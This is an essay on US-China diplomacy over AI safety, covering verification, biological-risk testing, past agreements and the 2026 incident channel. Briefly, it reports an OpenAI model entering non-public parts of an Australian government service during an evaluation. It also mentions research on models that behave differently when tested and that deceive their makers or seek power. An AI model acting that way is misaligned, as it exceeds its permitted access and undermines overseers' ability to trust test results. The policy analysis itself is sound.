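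Even adversaries have agreed to **verified limits** on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their 1987 missile treaty partly with a device that told missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable measurement can show that a system will cause harm.

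Governments would therefore have to limit what goes into a model or how well it performs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible rule that would cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. To check the cap on code, inspectors would have to examine the training data, which companies guard closely, or rely on a technical system to examine it for them.

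Such an agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development and finds that it can last only while the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed either country's gain from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project takes less and less time to complete.

Suppose a government that cheats would at first need 12 months to reach the most advanced level, and its computing power doubles every year. After one year it would need 6 months, and after two years 3. If the other government takes 3 months to notice and respond, it can no longer deter cheating after the second year. In one of Gan's own examples, cooperation can last almost 19 months.

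Countries may accept intrusive checks if they are frightened enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. As a first step for AI, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the US and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and report on their models' abilities. This would help each judge how close the other was to a dangerous system, but a government that feared sabotage might worry that revealing the locations of its data centres would make them easier to attack.

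### An example: testing for biological-weapons risk

Suppose American and Chinese experts meet to exchange methods of testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could begin with the design of an uplift trial, in which researchers give people with no training in biology a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. Half can use the internet and the model, and the other half only the internet. If 30 percent succeed with the model and 10 percent without it, the model's uplift is 20 percentage points.

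A content test counts how often a model refuses harmful questions, which doesn't measure uplift. A model that refuses 95 percent of the time may still give a patient user enough help to cause harm in its remaining answers. The uplift trial would therefore have filled a gap that Siddiqui and his co-authors found in Chinese testing in 2024.

Much of what the experts need to exchange is ordinary statistics. Researchers need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 percent at the usual significance level, and nearly 700 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent. A laboratory that tested 20 people and found no uplift would have learned very little, and a foreign expert could explain why without naming any pathogens.

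Other parts of the testing are more sensitive. Quick automated tests use questions written by specialists, and a developer could train a model on those questions or use the score to guide a weapons project. Rivals should keep the questions private, as well as the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards and detailed results showing where the model helped most. Bucknall and his co-authors note early trials of secure systems that keep test data private. Such a system might run one country's questions on the other's model and report only a score, though even that would reveal something about the model's ability.

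A Chinese weapons programme could misuse the trial design to find out which AI system helps most. It would probably gain little, because the trial measures how much AI helps beginners, and a state programme can hire trained biologists. The design therefore passes Sheehan's test better than the specialist questions do. Allies could share all of this material, but rivals should share only the trial design and general advice on setting thresholds. Even adversaries could share the statistical methods, most of which are already public.

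American testers could partly check whether Chinese developers had used the advice, because they can download many leading Chinese models and run the trial themselves. Chinese testers can't download the leading American models, so Beijing might ask for some other evidence in return. But terrorists can download a model as soon as American testers can, so the exchange would reduce the danger much more if the Chinese government required developers to run the trial before release.

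### Do the safest topics matter least?

Siddiqui and his co-authors concede that talks would not necessarily be most valuable where the two countries have common ground. In the comparison of the four risks, protocols look safe largely because they contain little new. Both countries want reliable AI products, but companies already have a commercial reason to make them. Officials could spend years defining an "incident" while companies in both countries built systems that nobody knew how to control.

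Verification research is the best counterexample, because it carries fairly low risk and any serious limit on AI would depend on it. Governments can also start the research before they agree on a limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it at the time, partly because American officials doubted they could detect violations. In 1988 each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could similarly build systems to check how AI chips are used and then try to defeat each other's designs.

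Protecting model weights from thieves is another useful topic, since a stolen model could endanger both countries. Experts could agree on security standards without describing their own defences. But the standards would do little about the Chinese models that developers already publish, and better security would make it harder for each government to spy on the other's laboratories.

The case for discussing shared definitions and other very safe topics depends more on the cooperation they may lead to. Early contact between experts, for example, helped later cooperation on nuclear locks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue similarly for regular talks before an AI emergency. But regular meetings achieve little if nobody attending can act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*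 warns that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. Officials who choose topics only for their low risk will tend to choose definitions, even when a somewhat riskier exchange of test methods would prevent more harm.

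## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what came of it

Most of what the US and China have agreed on AI requires little trust. Since 2023 they have signed several general statements, held two publicly confirmed rounds of talks, in Geneva and New York, and promised each other a channel for warnings about AI incidents. By early December 2026 neither government had announced that the channel was working.

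### Agreements in 2023 and 2024

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and invited China despite opposition from some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks together.

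China took part in the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement and the United States refused. The most lasting result of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science. Both governments nominated experts to advise on its first edition, published in January 2025.

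Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risks. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. Officials still spoke of a second round that August, but it had not taken place when Biden left office.

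Each government also backed the other's AI resolution at the United Nations that year. The General Assembly adopted the American text on 21 March, with more than 120 sponsors, and the Chinese text on 1 July, with more than 140. This agreement didn't last either. The Assembly later set up a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its 40 members.

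The most specific agreement of this period, which Biden and Xi announced in Lima on 16 November 2024, was that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this rule in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the new element was China's public commitment. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* shows why the rule is worth having. It re-examines Cold War crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, and finds that an AI trained on the doctrines of the time might have decided to launch.

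However, the Lima statement does not address AI in warning systems. In 1983 a warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to believe it. If an AI had interpreted the sensor data and reported an attack with certainty, a human would still have made the decision, but with much less reason to doubt the alarm. Neither government has offered a way to verify the promise Biden and Xi did make. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, but the US and China did not.

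### The pause in 2025

The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that partnering with authoritarian governments on technology was never worthwhile in the long term. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, but the leaders did not announce a dialogue on it.

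A month later Treasury Secretary Bessent described the relationship in terms close to the middle view. "We're always going to be rivals. That's natural", he said in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025), adding that the two countries could do some things together. Bessent later led the American side in the AI talks of 2026.

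The two known rounds of talks were 28 months apart. When the delegations met in Geneva, no company had released a model trained to reason at length before answering. By the next round, AI agents were doing much of programmers' work, and officials in both countries were worried about models that could carry out cyberattacks.

### What unofficial talks contributed

Scientists, company employees and former officials kept meeting while their governments did not. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Brookings study of Cold War crises is connected with that dialogue. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva at talks that a private mediation group arranged.

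The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, they warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. The group met in Venice that September and called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies.

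It is hard to show that any of this changed policy. Participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had worked on AI and nuclear weapons before the Lima statement, but American officials didn't need outsiders to suggest a rule that was already in US policy. Biden and Xi agreed to official talks a month after Kissinger and Allison publicly proposed such talks, though officials would have been preparing the summit well before the proposal appeared.

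The incident channel has a similar history. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from outside government, calls for a narrow, voluntary, bilateral channel that carries only technical information and imposes no enforceable commitments. Bessent's proposal in September 2026 was similar. The recommendations may not have been its source, since OpenAI had also called for secure channels to share information about AI threats, and such a modest first step is fairly obvious. The unofficial work probably did more to give officials a design they could use quickly than to persuade them that a channel was worth having.

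Unofficial talks also can't commit anyone. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that the official dialogue matters even if it achieves little at first, because it signals that China's top leaders approve, which lets Chinese experts and companies take part more freely.

### AI enters the trade talks

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern rose in both capitals after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Fudan University concluded that the summit had helped put AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".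 Two months after the summit, the governments had still published few details.

Chow quotes an unusually frank American argument for holding talks anyway. Jeannette Chu, who had handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going. Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may reassure Americans who think that talks only help Beijing, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it good reason to say as little as possible.

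The talks finally took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

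Greer said the two sides had kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the discussion. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the American side had planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information.

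China was less specific. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and Chinese officials did not say at first whether they accepted the American proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, as other departments had run the earlier talks in Geneva.

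Holding AI talks alongside trade talks has advantages. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, and the funding ban that restricts the White House science office does not cover the Treasury. But trade negotiators are not specialists in testing AI models, and they are used to exchanging concessions. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could also more easily disrupt AI talks in that setting, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

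### The Washington agreement in two versions

On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match.

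The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House expected the next exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November, and did not mention a change of name.

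The difference in names could matter if the two sides have to decide what the channel covers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many researchers use it only for systems far more capable than people. An official from either country who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary model was not superintelligent. The Chinese wording is clearer, which matters because a faulty ordinary model can also cause serious harm.

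The Americans immediately set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US had also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI. This position is consistent with the deal, because two governments can warn each other about accidents without accepting anyone else's rules. But it makes the arrangement harder to extend to other countries, even though an AI incident could begin in any of them.

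Analysts thought the results were modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

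Some in the industry wanted more. The day before the leaders met, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. The US and China started with alerts between themselves. This is easier because neither side has to give anything up, but their first joint measure will operate only after something has gone wrong.

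At a Brookings discussion in October, American experts set low targets for the next round. Matt Sheehan hoped the governments would make the dialogue structured and continuous, and find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both goals were feasible and suggested beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information, including cases already in the news. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data such negotiations would need.

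Sheehan also named two technical subjects that the earlier comparison of safety methods would place in the middle of the range. One was how to build a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, that can contain a capable model during tests. The other was how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Both problems make a laboratory's own safety results less reliable, so each country has a reason to want the other to solve them.

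### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also said they would set up a direct channel so that either could promptly report serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

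The plan to exchange testing practices goes further than the September announcements, which mentioned only views on risks and benefits. But the exchange was an American expectation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing. Shi and Liu's Chinese report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks but left out the exchange of methods. Beijing may have wanted to wait for the talks, but without its public confirmation, nobody outside the two governments can treat the exchange as agreed.

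Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, The Straits Times reported. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new chip curbs.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. In Xinhua's account, he said cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud had brought positive results, but described AI only as something the two countries should work on. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Its account describes no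 specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Did the November round take place?

There is no public report that the round of talks took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were moving forward. The next day, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the round as planned for that month. By 5 December, neither government had published an outcome.

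The officials may have met quietly, since in September the commerce ministry confirmed the AI discussion several days after it happened. Or one or both governments might count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, because Bessent had said the summit would itself advance the dialogue. It would be a poor substitute, since the leaders talked for about an hour, also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, and could not have compared test methods in any detail. A delay of a few weeks would be normal in diplomacy. It would look worse if it were connected with the chip curbs, but there is no evidence of that so far.

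Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) and other previews mention the meeting but no planned AI agreement. The trade truce, which expires less than four weeks after the summit, will compete with AI for attention. The United States has also asked the G20 to leave AI alone, so a wider declaration is unlikely. The most useful result would be a small one, such as naming the officials responsible for the channel.

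In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert system works only after a problem occurs. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices comes close to this, but it would not require developers to follow any of those practices.

### What the incident channel still lacks

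The governments have not announced who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared understanding of when to send a warning or how to respond to one, so one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

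The first Cold War hotline solved a simpler problem, which was slow communication. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegram, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. The hotline, set up in 1963, was faster, and leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as Lawfare recounts. But it did not settle what each side had to report. The two governments agreed on that in a 1971 treaty on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging notices.

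| Question | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | An unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems | "Incidents", with no published definition |
| Who handles it? | The leaders' hotline for emergencies; from 1988, centres staffed day and night | Not announced |
| What must the sender do? | Make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it | Not announced |
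| Do they give notice of planned events? | Yes, for some missile launches towards the other country | No such rule announced |

AI makes the first question harder than it was for nuclear weapons. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were accessed. If the service had been Chinese, an American official would have had to decide whether this was a national security incident. Nobody was hurt, and the data may have been of little value. But Chinese officials who found the intrusion themselves would have seen an American system inside a government network, and might not have believed it got there by accident.

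Silence can become more dangerous once a channel exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials discover an American AI in a power company's network and see a 20 percent chance that it is a deliberate attack. They expect Washington to send a warning in 90 percent of accidents, and to send a false one in 30 percent of attacks to buy time. Their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 8 percent (0.06 out of 0.78) if a warning arrives and rises to about 64 percent (0.14 out of 0.22) if none does.

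Now suppose the channel is badly staffed, so that a warning gets through in only 30 percent of accidents. A warning is then equally likely after an accident or an attack, so the officials' estimate stays at 20 percent whether or not they receive one. The worst case is that Beijing expects prompt warnings while Washington stays silent because it considers the event too minor to report. A shared reporting threshold would prevent that mistake, but if it were very low, officials who receive hundreds of trivial notices may miss a serious one.

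China's past conduct is another reason for caution. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, the two governments have negotiated several crisis lines since the 1990s, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried calling, the phone rang for hours in an empty room. This may be partly because a Chinese officer who answers without instructions takes a personal risk, and because Chinese strategists have long suspected that crisis lines encourage the United States to operate closer to China's coast.

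Practice could reduce these problems. The outside recommendations for the channel call for regular exchanges when there is no emergency, so that the people at each end know each other and the equipment works. The two governments could start with monthly test messages, then discuss past cases such as the Australian one, which Chan's proposal to use public information would allow. They could also agree in advance on the first messages in an emergency, for example that the government receiving a warning will acknowledge it within an hour and the sender will say whether it has stopped the model. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work.

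### Which view the record fits

The record best fits the view that the US and China are rivals who can cooperate on shared dangers. They kept chips out of the AI talks, agreed on a narrow measure that helps both about equally, and went on competing.

But supporters of this view can point to few results. Three years after Bletchley, no public evidence shows that official talks have led any laboratory in either country to test a model more carefully. Later events also weaken Bessent's claim in May that China was talking because America was ahead. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 9 percent in May and about 3 percent in October. Benchmarks are a rough measure of a lead, but if America's lead had made China willing to talk, China's interest should have weakened as the gap narrowed, yet it agreed to the channel in September.

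That agreement is awkward for people who see China as an adversary. McGuire interpreted the Geneva talks as Beijing using safety to get technology, but in September Beijing accepted a dialogue that offered none. They can reply that Beijing gave up nothing either. It has not disclosed any test results or accepted any limit, and Roytburg observes that Xi's language lets China present itself as the responsible power. Their reply would be much weaker if China used the channel to report a serious failure in one of its own models, with some harm to its reputation.

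Supporters of partnership can quote both governments. Even Bessent spoke in November of recognising where "common purpose must prevail over competing interests". But by public accounts, the United States, which calls China a rival, proposed the alert system and the exchange of test methods, and China, which speaks of partnership, has yet to endorse the exchange publicly.
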